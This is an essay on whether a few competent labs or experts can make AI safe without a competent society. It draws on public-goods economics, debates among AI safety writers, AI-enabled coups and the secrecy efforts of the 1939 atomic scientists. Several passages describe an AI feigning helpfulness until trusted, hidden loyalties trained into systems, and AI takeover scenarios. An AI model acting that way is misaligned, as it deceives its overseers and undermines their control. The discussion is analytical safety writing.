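# Whether a competent few can make AI safe without a competent society

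## What the question asks

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether people misuse a system, the system breaks down, or it pursues aims nobody meant it to have. Its best-known technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, because people might not get a second chance to control it.

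People who worry about AI safety disagree about who has to be competent. Some hold that advanced AI will go well only if societies as a whole handle hard problems well, with governments, companies and courts each doing their part. Others think a few competent laboratories, officials and technical experts could be enough, even if the rest of society handles such problems poorly. The answer affects whether a worried person should devote a career or a fortune to repairing institutions or to helping a small number of people in key positions make AI safe.

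### Civilizational adequacy

Civilizational adequacy is how well a society's institutions, taken together, notice serious problems and deal with them. The idea comes from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on when an outsider can expect to do better than established experts. Yudkowsky starts with what he thinks civilization does best, which is pricing large companies' shares relative to one another over a few months. Thousands of well-paid people look for errors in these prices, and when they trade to profit from an error, their trades also correct it.

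Few other parts of society come close, and a society can be adequate at one task but not another. A country can price Microsoft stock to the nearest five cents and yet, Yudkowsky suspects, never have tested much brighter lamps on patients whose winter depression resists the standard ones. Judging adequacy task by task also answers the complaint that every society looks inadequate next to an imaginary smarter one.

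His main example of failure is the Bank of Japan. He says it created too little money for years, which cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Japan was rich, and professionals ran the bank. Ben Bernanke and other prominent economists had published the diagnosis, and the government had pressed the bank to change course, but the bank refused. Only the bank controlled the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Traders who saw the mistake could not profit from it either, since share prices already reflected it.

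The case is shaky proof of a trillion-dollar blunder. Yudkowsky points to real growth of 2.3% immediately after a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale in 2013. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* replies that Japan then saw no substantial sustained inflation until at least 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2%. The critic thinks the results fail to vindicate Yudkowsky, not that the new policy was wrong. A reader's comment under the book's first chapter adds that output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, which was slower than the 2.0% in the United States but not a collapse. The example still illustrates how an error can last when one body has sole authority and gains nothing by changing its mind.

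None of that requires anyone to be stupid, ill-meaning or poor, so adequacy is different from intelligence, good intentions and wealth. The stock traders achieve adequacy without good intentions, and good intentions can exist without adequacy. Suppose a medical project needs one scientist and one funder, and the funders want only to save lives but the scientists chase citations. A cheap life-saving project that would earn few citations then goes undone until one scientist turns up who will accept a duller publication record, and that one person is enough to fix the problem. If the funders chase prestige as well, a public-spirited scientist finds no money and the occasional public-spirited funder finds no scientist, so the project stays undone even though both of them exist.

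### The few and their four tasks

A competent minority is a small set of people or organisations that understand a danger, are willing to act on it and are in a position to do so. A lone scientist facing prestige-hungry funders may understand the danger and be willing to act, but is not in a position to. People also disagree about how competent the few must be, and Yudkowsky has listed what an adequate AI project would need.

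The optimists are counting on substitution, in which the minority's competence produces the safe outcome even though most other actors remain incompetent or indifferent. A similar idea in economics is Mancur Olson's "privileged group", a set of actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they will supply a shared benefit whatever others contribute. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies Olson's term to the great powers, which might set and enforce AI safety standards for their own reasons and incidentally protect everyone else. It adds that powers acting alone may also provoke one another into racing, which would reduce the benefit.

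The distinction between a competent few and a competent society blurs when the few act by persuading others. If a few scientists convince one president to give an order, the few are responsible for the result, since the rest of the government hasn't changed. But if they convince a legislature to found an agency that handles the danger for fifty years, they have only started the process, and the society has become more competent.

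Depending on the case, a competent minority may have to solve a technical problem, hold back from something dangerous, persuade people in power, or stop others from going ahead. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, because the obstacles are different.

Solving a technical problem takes talent and time, but it usually has to be done only once. Holding back takes little talent, but a group has to keep doing it every day, even though it may have more and more to lose by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a company that sincerely wants to keep its safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, so its rivals have little reason to hold back too. Persuasion depends on what the listener stands to lose. If Yudkowsky is right about Japan, economists had worked out how to fix its monetary policy long before anyone with authority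 acted, and the policy changed only after Shinzo Abe campaigned on it.

Stopping others requires power over them and a way to know what they are doing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take international cooperation. A brilliant laboratory has no special advantage in checking compliance across countries.

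### Best-shot, weakest-link and summed goods

Safety from a shared danger is what economists call a public good. Everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the next. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set two other rules beside that one. If person *i* contributes *gᵢ*, the total *G* can be

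- the sum, *G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ*. Greenhouse gas emissions work this way: the climate responds to the total, and every tonne avoided counts the same.
- the minimum, *G = min(gᵢ)*, the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each owner builds the dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody.
- the maximum, *G = max(gᵢ)*, the best-shot rule. Once one laboratory has a working vaccine formula, the failed attempts elsewhere no longer matter.

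The last two can have very different odds of success. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding the vaccine, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. If ten owners each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their dykes in repair, the chance that the island stays dry is only 60%, even though each owner is far more likely to succeed than each team.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian works out who does the work when each person weighs the value of a safe system, *v*, against the burden of effort, *c*. Under the best-shot rule, the person with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the others do nothing. The same happens in his model when efforts are summed. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets everyone's level of effort, because effort beyond that level does not make the system safer. Adding people to a varied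 group may therefore help under the best-shot rule, by bringing in someone with a higher ratio than anyone so far, but hurt under the weakest-link rule, by bringing in someone with a lower one. If everyone had the same ratio, the size of the group would make no difference under the weakest-link rule.

This distinction largely determines what a competent minority can do alone. A few people who care a great deal can supply a best-shot good by themselves, but not a weakest-link good.

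Weakest-link problems are not necessarily hopeless, though. Suppose two neighbours can each pay 1 for a stretch of dyke, and each receives 2 if both stretches exist and nothing otherwise. If both build, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one builds, he loses 1 and the other gets nothing, so a neighbour who expects the other to build has no reason to shirk. With a vaccine, by contrast, each is tempted to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding was least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. People who care about equally and expect one another to build may manage a weakest-link problem rather well, but it becomes harder when one of them hardly cares.

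The economist Michael Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a careful owner on Anarchia could protect his plot without his neighbour's help by also building a wall along its inner boundary. If two people split a square island, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square, and enclosing a plot completely takes a wall three sides long. Protecting a plot alone therefore takes half as much wall again, which is wasteful but possible. The weakest-link rule holds only where nobody can build that inner wall.

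### Which of these AI safety resembles

It resembles more than one of them. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, uses a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett that includes mutual restraint, a category missing from Hirshleifer's three. Here the good consists in countries *not* doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Grace groups solving the technical problems of controlling a superintelligence with asteroid defence, since one country's best effort could supply either. Grace dentifies mutual restraint with countries not racing to build a superintelligence and not seizing its benefits for themselves.

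An alignment method that every developer adopts is close to a best-shot good. Only one laboratory has to find it, and the others can be mediocre as long as they adopt it. But that is a large condition. If the method has no drawbacks for developers, they will probably adopt it. If it slows training or makes the product worse, each has a reason to skip it, and the least careful developer determines the outcome.

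*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances, such as risk evaluations and certain verification mechanisms, give little competitive edge, so rivals can share them much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Blomquist and colleagues likewise think that testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms can be cleanly separated from the work of making AI more capable, but they do not think alignment research can be. Alignment is the standard example of a best shot, yet the laboratory that solves it may also have learned how to build stronger models, and may not want to share that knowledge with its competitors.

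Not releasing a dangerous system is close to a weakest-link good. If nine developers refuse and the tenth goes ahead, everyone lives with the result. The lazy owner on Anarchia saves the price of a wall but drowns with the rest. The tenth developer is in one respect worse, because it may win customers and power by releasing first, and its managers may sincerely believe the danger is small. The comforting result about free riding depends on nobody profiting from being the weakest link, so it does not apply here. Brooks's inner wall might still apply to some dangers. If a released model helps criminals break into computers, a hospital with well-maintained software is safer whatever the developer did. It is hard to think of a wall that would help against a superintelligence outside anyone's control.

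In late 2026 only a handful of frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time, are in a position to make these choices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States. According to the newsletter *the dark forest of ai cooperation* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot is only slightly behind with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. All of these developers work under race pressure, the incentive to cut caution because a rival may get there first. Developers can face this pressure even without bad motives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026 and that the heads of rival firms soon voiced support, yet each firm may reason that if it slows down, another will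 press ahead. A lead, the time or capability by which one developer is ahead of the next, eases the pressure. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on caution before a rival overtakes it.

Cases from physics, biology and the software business have little else in common, but the same four questions apply to each.

- Which of the four tasks did the few face? Many of the famous successes involve more than one, and the few may have managed only the easiest.
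- How many actors could undo their work? Two governments can watch each other. With an open-weight model, the number is everyone who has downloaded it.
- How strong was the incentive to undo it? Restraint that costs nobody anything says little about restraint under race pressure.
- Could anyone see cheating? In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can develop capabilities in private for a while before deploying them. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival is able to respond, and the more it gains by breaking ranks.

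## What AI safety writers have argued

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by the few people already worried about it. If so, ordinary leaders are competent enough and a competent minority isn't needed.

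### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser set out a three-step argument that a competent few could make AI safe without a competent society. He credited its structure to Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, but noted that Shulman might not endorse the details. Muehlhauser also said that he took little comfort from the argument.

- Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI. New ideas in the field often take years of tweaking, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly.
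- If leaders see the signals, they will probably take safety measures. They had dealt with the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, and AI that escapes control would hurt them too.
- If they take safety measures, things will go fine. They can find the best expert opinion by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and arms races are not insurmountable.

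Muehlhauser doubted every step. He saw more than a 10% chance that no visible signals would come, thought elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. Success by this route requires every step to succeed, so even chances of 90%, 80% and 70% give only about a 50% chance overall. In *Elites and AI* (2013), a follow-up that collects other people's opinions, his own answer was "probably not".

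Events have since supported the first step. In July 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that year, said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that researchers had already had two and a half years with systems clever enough to show early versions of the dangers but too weak to take over. Some writers had once expected AI to go from the level of a chimpanzee to beyond Einstein with hardly a pause.

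The second step looks worse. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most honoured researchers, said they were very concerned, the heads of the top AI companies signed a letter on the risk of extinction, and Britain held an international summit. Karnofsky says that after this, even fairly moderate attempts at regulation met "incredible hostility" and failed. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the prospect of AI's benefits, not its risks, was by then driving many political decisions. Both men work at Anthropic, so neither is neutral, but here they are reporting a disappointment. Concern about the risks can return, as the response to Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026 suggests, but for some years leaders had plenty of warning and did little about it.

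Asteroids are also an easy case because nobody makes money by bringing one closer. The people quoted in *Elites and AI* disagree about how much the profit motive matters. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, pointed out that nobody profits if AI runs away and kills everyone, which gives people a strong reason to solve the problem together. The economist James Miller replied in effect that an investor may ignore exactly that outcome. He imagined a racehorse whose defeat would end the world. If the horse has one chance in ten of winning and pays five to one, she is normally a bad bet, but money is worthless if she loses, so the bettor counts only the outcomes in which he can collect. Miller's reasoning assumes that the bet doesn't affect whether the world ends. It therefore applies to a developer who is sure that somebody else will build the dangerous system if he doesn't, but not to one who thinks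 his own restraint would help. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not explain why.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a more careful case for hope. He expected each problem of controlling AI to be slightly harder than the last, with slightly worse consequences for getting it wrong, so that commercial pressure would keep solutions from falling too far behind. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought that even in a relatively optimistic scenario, with steady progress in AI and apparent progress on safety, some system would probably cross a threshold eventually and escape control, and that any last-minute effort by elites would likely come too late. They disagree about whether the failures that matter will first appear in a small, survivable form. If they do, ordinary competence could be enough.

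### Yudkowsky's adequate project

Yudkowsky has never thought that a competent few could make AI safe without a competent society. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) in November 2017 to answer a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like, and MIRI published it five years later. It lists six requirements for a group that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and describes several grades for each, from a token effort to an adequate one and sometimes beyond.

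| Requirement | Token effort | Adequate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of alignment work do not control the project | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if it tries to give the AI away |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some findings secret, at some cost to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
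| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Nobody talks openly of becoming dictator | Leaders have explicit long-run aims for everyone's benefit, and put not destroying humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI does not obey automatically | A person who has invented deep safety measures leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority |
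| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | It can get things done two years before anyone else |

He thought the project needed a long lead because, for at least a year, it would have a system that it could not yet safely use to stop others, but that anyone could make lethal by removing the safeguards and running it at full power. If the code leaked during that time, he expected some state or company to do just that. Even the main ideas could cause trouble, because a rival who had them might build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. If the time needed fell in proportion to the labour, a rival of equal size could repeat a year's work in about five weeks. Closure and security are on the list because the lead is worth very little without them.

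Yudkowsky applies something close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule inside the project. When a group with adequate secrecy merges with a sloppier one, he rates the combined group's secrecy no higher than the sloppier group's, because it now includes unscreened people. The six requirements work similarly, since a project must meet all of them. If a project had an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six less than 2% of the time. At 80% each, it would do so 26% of the time. The chances are surely not independent, because people who take one requirement seriously probably take the others seriously too, but the list is still long enough to rule out nearly everybody.

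In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good had no project to join, and MIRI stated publicly that it knew of no project that met all the conditions, though it saw ways that one might. The resource requirement has since become harder to meet. Yudkowsky regarded Google's DeepMind as the obvious candidate for a two-year lead, but no frontier developer in late 2026 is that far ahead of the others.

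An adequate project would have to manage all four of a competent minority's tasks. It must solve alignment, hold back while it does so, persuade its own board, and then use its AI to keep the next project from destroying the world. The last task is the one Yudkowsky later gave up on. In a 2021 discussion that MIRI published, he said that even a handful of coordinated projects, or of major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. His reasoning, spelled out over several replies, has three premises:

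- Once one group can build AGI, others will be able to within about two years.
- The first group can stop them only with an AI powerful enough to be very dangerous itself.
- Making an AI that powerful safe takes longer than the time available.

A participant objected that this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was technical, given any level of future coordination he found remotely plausible. The disagreement is mostly about whether to treat weak governments or slow progress on alignment as fixed. Slow progress would not be fatal if governments could reliably stop everyone from building dangerous AI. Their weakness would matter less if alignment were quick.

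The second premise is the easiest to doubt. States can stop things by means well short of nuclear war, and Karnofsky notes that the United States has imposed its wishes on other countries through threats, soft power and cyberattacks, without any treaty. Yudkowsky himself now sees a larger role for governments. When the 2017 document came out, his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote beneath it that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of MIRI, felt their past alignment research had failed. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. Only some governments would still need to act at first, but they would have to make the ban binding on all the others.

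### Luck and partial measures

Karnofsky took the other side in 2023, arguing that people might handle AI about as badly as possible and still survive. He calls this "success without dignity", a play on Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity. In his earlier success stories, a leading AI company and an organisation that sets and monitors standards had to make a great many good choices. In the new one, he assumed that the community worried about AI takeover would hardly grow and that nobody would have a brilliant new idea.

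In the first of the story's two phases, developers build AI of roughly human ability, and either it turns out not to be set on seizing power or simple measures keep it in check. For example, developers might train other AI systems to argue that it is dangerous, or test it intensively with fake chances to misbehave. Karnofsky thinks alignment at this level could be trivial or extremely hard. He compares such systems to people, many of whom have bad motives and would like to rule the world, though most still do useful work and follow the rules.

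In the second phase, developers put these systems to work on safety. 80,000 Hours reports him saying that a few months could yield up to millions of person-years of research. A million copies working for three months at human speed would do 250,000 person-years, and at ten times human speed they would do 2.5 million, so the arithmetic is plausible. That effort might produce a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, a demonstration of danger so convincing that governments impose strict rules, or something else that reduces the risk, such as software that finds and closes security holes faster than attackers can use them.

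He lists three main objections. AI might surpass human ability too quickly for anyone to use the window, it might be very hard to build capable AI without dangerous ambitions, and a few hostile systems might do enormous damage even when friendly ones outnumber them. He thought each less than 50% likely, but together they could still make the plan likely to fail. If each had a 40% chance, and the three were independent and each was fatal, the plan would have only about a 22% chance of success. In 2025 he put the chance of a good outcome at roughly even, which under the same assumptions would require each objection to be no more than about 21% likely. He could reply that the objections overlap and that none is certain to be fatal. In 2023 he also claimed only that the chance of a good outcome was above 10%.

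Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky in 2025, worried that solving alignment would still leave misuse, seizures of power by people, and whatever new weapons the AI helps invent, and that people would have to survive all of them. Karnofsky answered that these risks are not independent, because cooperative AI would help with each in turn. He offered COVID-19 as a precedent. He thinks most of the policy response made little sense and some of it did harm, but a vaccine came quickly and greatly reduced the danger. However, one successful effort can be enough to produce a vaccine, and this one protected the people who took it even if their neighbours refused. An alignment method doesn't protect anyone from a developer who skips it, unless the careful developers' systems can also hold that developer's system in check.

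Success of this kind would not be a case of a competent few making up for an incompetent society, since the few might be mediocre too. Karnofsky does not advise anyone to rely on it. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, and said he could see no way to bring the risk down to a low level without government policy playing an important part. In the meantime he favours partial measures, such as safety methods cheap enough for companies indifferent to safety to adopt. His wife is a co-founder and the president of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it.

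Much of the quarrel comes down to where the world stands on what both writers call the logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. If *x* measures how well people are doing, the chance of success is

*P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*.

Raising *x* by 1 lifts *P* to 73% if it starts at 50%, but only to 2.7% if it starts at 1%. Yudkowsky thinks the world is on the flat bottom of the curve, where modest improvements in many places add very little to *P* and only a project that is outstanding in every respect can raise it much. Karnofsky thinks the world is somewhere on the slope, where a slightly better-secured laboratory or an imperfect safety standard is well worth having. Nobody has measured *x*, and each man's advice is sensible if he is right about its value.

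### Picking the right few

Even if Yudkowsky is right that only an exceptionally careful group can make AI safe, somebody still has to choose its members, fund them and obey them, usually an ordinary politician, investor or chief executive. It takes less ability to pick a good expert, such as a surgeon, than to be one, but how much less is an open question.

Yudkowsky calls alignment mindset the hardest of his six requirements because he thinks people who lack it struggle to recognise it in others. He borrows the programmer and investor Paul Graham's idea that people without taste in design cannot tell who the good designers are. Someone with ordinary caution, he writes, may be unable to recognise the next level of caution, and someone with none cannot tell useful worry from an executive's empty remarks about safety. A rich donor or government that starts a new project will therefore get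 a careless one by default. In 2017 Yudkowsky concluded that avoiding this essentially meant trusting him or Soares, or possibly Christiano.

Someone with rare insight would reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, but so would someone who wrongly believed he had it. If Yudkowsky is right, most readers cannot tell whether he has that insight.

In the argument for hope, leaders identify competent people by simple signs such as Nobel prizes. Leaders can find very able people this way, including Hinton, who won a Nobel prize in 2024 and is worried about AI. But he and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who regards fears of extinction by AI as badly overblown. A minister who follows the prizes hears both views from people of equal standing and still cannot tell which to believe. Prizes also reward discoveries rather than caution. Yudkowsky suggests a different crude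 sign: he advises anyone determined to look without his help to begin with a brilliant computer security researcher rather than a brilliant machine-learning researcher, so he must think that some outward signs are better than nothing.

A made-up example shows how reliable a sign of competence has to be. Suppose 100 people could lead a project's safety work and five of them have the necessary depth. A test passes 90% of those five and only 20% of the others, which is quite good by hiring standards. On average, 4.5 people with the necessary depth and 19 without it will pass, so a leader who picks at random from those who pass will choose someone with that depth about 19% of the time. For the leader's odds to be better than even, the test must pass fewer than 5% of the people who lack it. Ambitious candidates will also learn to sound worried once that helps people get hired.

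Public debate seems to be a poor test of who is competent. Amodei argues that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent during the peak of concern in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and that a backlash was then inevitable. Others in the field would no doubt disagree with him about who is sensible, and such disagreement makes competent people hard to identify.

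Results may be a better guide than reputations to who is competent at AI safety. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that safety research used to be largely theory and persuasion, but that much of it now has measurable outcomes. A manager who understands little about AI can still see whether a new filter stops people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. Competent people are therefore easier to spot when they work on dangers that tests can detect, but not when the danger stays hidden. Karnofsky says an AI that wanted power might do best by being perfectly helpful and harmless until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Before that point, a team that had made its AI safe would have the same record as a team that had failed to notice the danger.

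Even a leader who finds the right people has to keep listening to them when following their advice means giving something up. By Yudkowsky's account, the Bank of Japan had expert advice and did not follow it. So deferring well takes a fair amount of general competence. Leaders do not have to understand alignment, but they have to know that they need help, choose people by a better sign than fame, and give those people real authority before the results are known. Far more people could meet that standard than could meet Yudkowsky's six, but the governments that Karnofsky and Amodei describe were not meeting it.

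### When the few are the danger

If the right people get the authority, the money and a long lead, everyone else has to worry about how they will use them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, even an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this.

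Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse orders or go on strike, and AI that does their jobs removes that check. A head of state might openly require military robots to obey him personally. The head of an AI project might train a hidden loyalty to himself into one generation of systems and have that generation build it into the next, until the armed forces were buying equipment that was secretly loyal to him. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or hack military systems. Davidson and colleagues add that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

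An adequate project of Yudkowsky's kind would come uncomfortably close to this. It would be secretive, years ahead of everyone else, and led by a technical chief with almost unlimited authority, whose colleagues might be ready to wipe the disks if their own board gave the wrong order. He expected its command to hold a single effective veto over anything anyone did with AGI. He warned that a command with bad values could permanently lose nearly everything good about the future, which is why his list includes commitment to the common good. But outsiders would have to judge that commitment, and people can hide a wish to rule the world at least as easily as a shallow understanding of alignment.

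A lead could also grow by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial advantage becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose a group's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and one group is a year ahead. At the start it produces 11% more than its rival. After eight years it produces twice as much, and shortly before the end of the ninth year it produces eleven times as much. With exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. A growing lead could give a cautious leader the time it needs, but it would also make that leader harder to overrule later.

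*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that concentrated power is dangerous but argues that it does not by itself amount to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain how that power would become harmful and why the usual corrections would fail. Spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because it may be impossible to monitor.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* replied that a human takeover might be the lesser evil. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and a coup would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the expected loss is 30% without a coup and 10% with one. Another reader pointed out a flaw in this argument. Someone who stages a coup against the wishes of most people has to trust the AI, because few humans will help to supervise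 it. If the AI then hands power back to him as ordered, it was probably well aligned, and the world was probably not heading for an AI takeover anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover in such worlds was really 5%, the coup has raised the expected loss from 5% to 10%. The 10% figure is also doubtful. Karnofsky guesses that a takeover by people is less likely than one by AI, though perhaps not by much, and that it might well be worse, since people can be vindictive.

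The more useful replies propose checks. Karnofsky would require everyone, including the chief executive, to show somebody else the plan and the data before training a model. He would also like AI systems to refuse to help with a seizure of power, but he fears that teaching them to report or sabotage their users would lead to false alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists internal power grabs among the emergencies that a single national project should plan for, alongside stolen models and threats of military action. It also proposes separating the people who measure the risks from the people who manage them. Not everyone will adopt such checks, and another commenter on the coups report observed that a leader who fears a rival will seize power through an AI company may simply install his own allies there.

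*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control of AI systems that serve a state among several bodies is useful only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. Suppose a country could regain control of a runaway project through its board and chief executive together, through a regulator and the chief executive, or through the company that owns the data centre and the chief executive. Four parties would share control, but the chief executive could block all three paths alone. If the regulator could act with the data centre's owner instead, blocking recovery would take at least two of them. The regulator would also have to understand the project well enough to know when to act, so the competent few would need competent people outside their own group.

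## The atomic scientists, 1939–1949

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron can break a uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. One fission releases a lot of energy for a single atom, but a bomb has to split trillions of trillions of atoms. If each fission releases enough neutrons to split two more nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings would split the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. By early 1939 physicists in several countries could see that such a chain reaction might be possible.

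Over the next ten years some of these physicists tried to keep the details from Hitler, then built the bomb for the United States, and then tried to influence what the government did with it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took part in all of this, and people who worry about new technologies have held him up as someone who saw a danger years ahead and acted in time. The physicists were far better at building the bomb than at withholding the details or persuading people in power.

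### Keeping fission secret

Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart notes in his 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. An official looking for the right expert that year would probably have picked someone else.

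The discovery of fission made Szilard's idea of a chain reaction plausible. He was in New York without a job, and he wanted to reach Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris before either of them published. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He called the possibility of a chain reaction remote and put it at 10%. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) reports that their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

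On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, saying that he was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent off their own papers on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority.

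The number of neutrons each fission releases largely decides whether a chain reaction is possible, and nobody had yet published it. Szilard and his friends drew up a plan to keep it out of print. Laboratories would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

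The plan quickly won support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, backed it, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its results. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to comply. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

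Joliot-Curie rejected the proposal. Around 5 April his team cabled that it was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported in February on neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish now. According to Weart, the French had several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping an unprecedented pact, especially when its only advocates seemed to be two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If somebody broke the pact, the French stood to lose the credit and perhaps the funding for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb.

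These were mostly sensible reasons, and Joliot-Curie had no way to check whether the others would keep their word. Szilard had an answer to the fear of losing out. Laboratories that kept their results secret could still read what the French published, but the French could not read theirs, so Joliot-Curie would eventually have to agree to secrecy. Columbia never tested this argument. George Pegram, head of its physics department, decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a promise of secrecy.

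On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Germany held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and started a secret project at the war office immediately afterwards. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their own authorities. By publishing, one laboratory had undone the restraint of all the others, a pattern philosophers have since named the unilateralist's curse.

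Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded, but success would probably have meant only a delay, and perhaps not a long one. Ord reports that after hearing of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a terrible new bomb as common knowledge in 1939. The conspirators were trying to keep secret one number that any sufficiently well-equipped laboratory could measure.

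### Censorship through the journals

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard pressed the government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral who was sitting in suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

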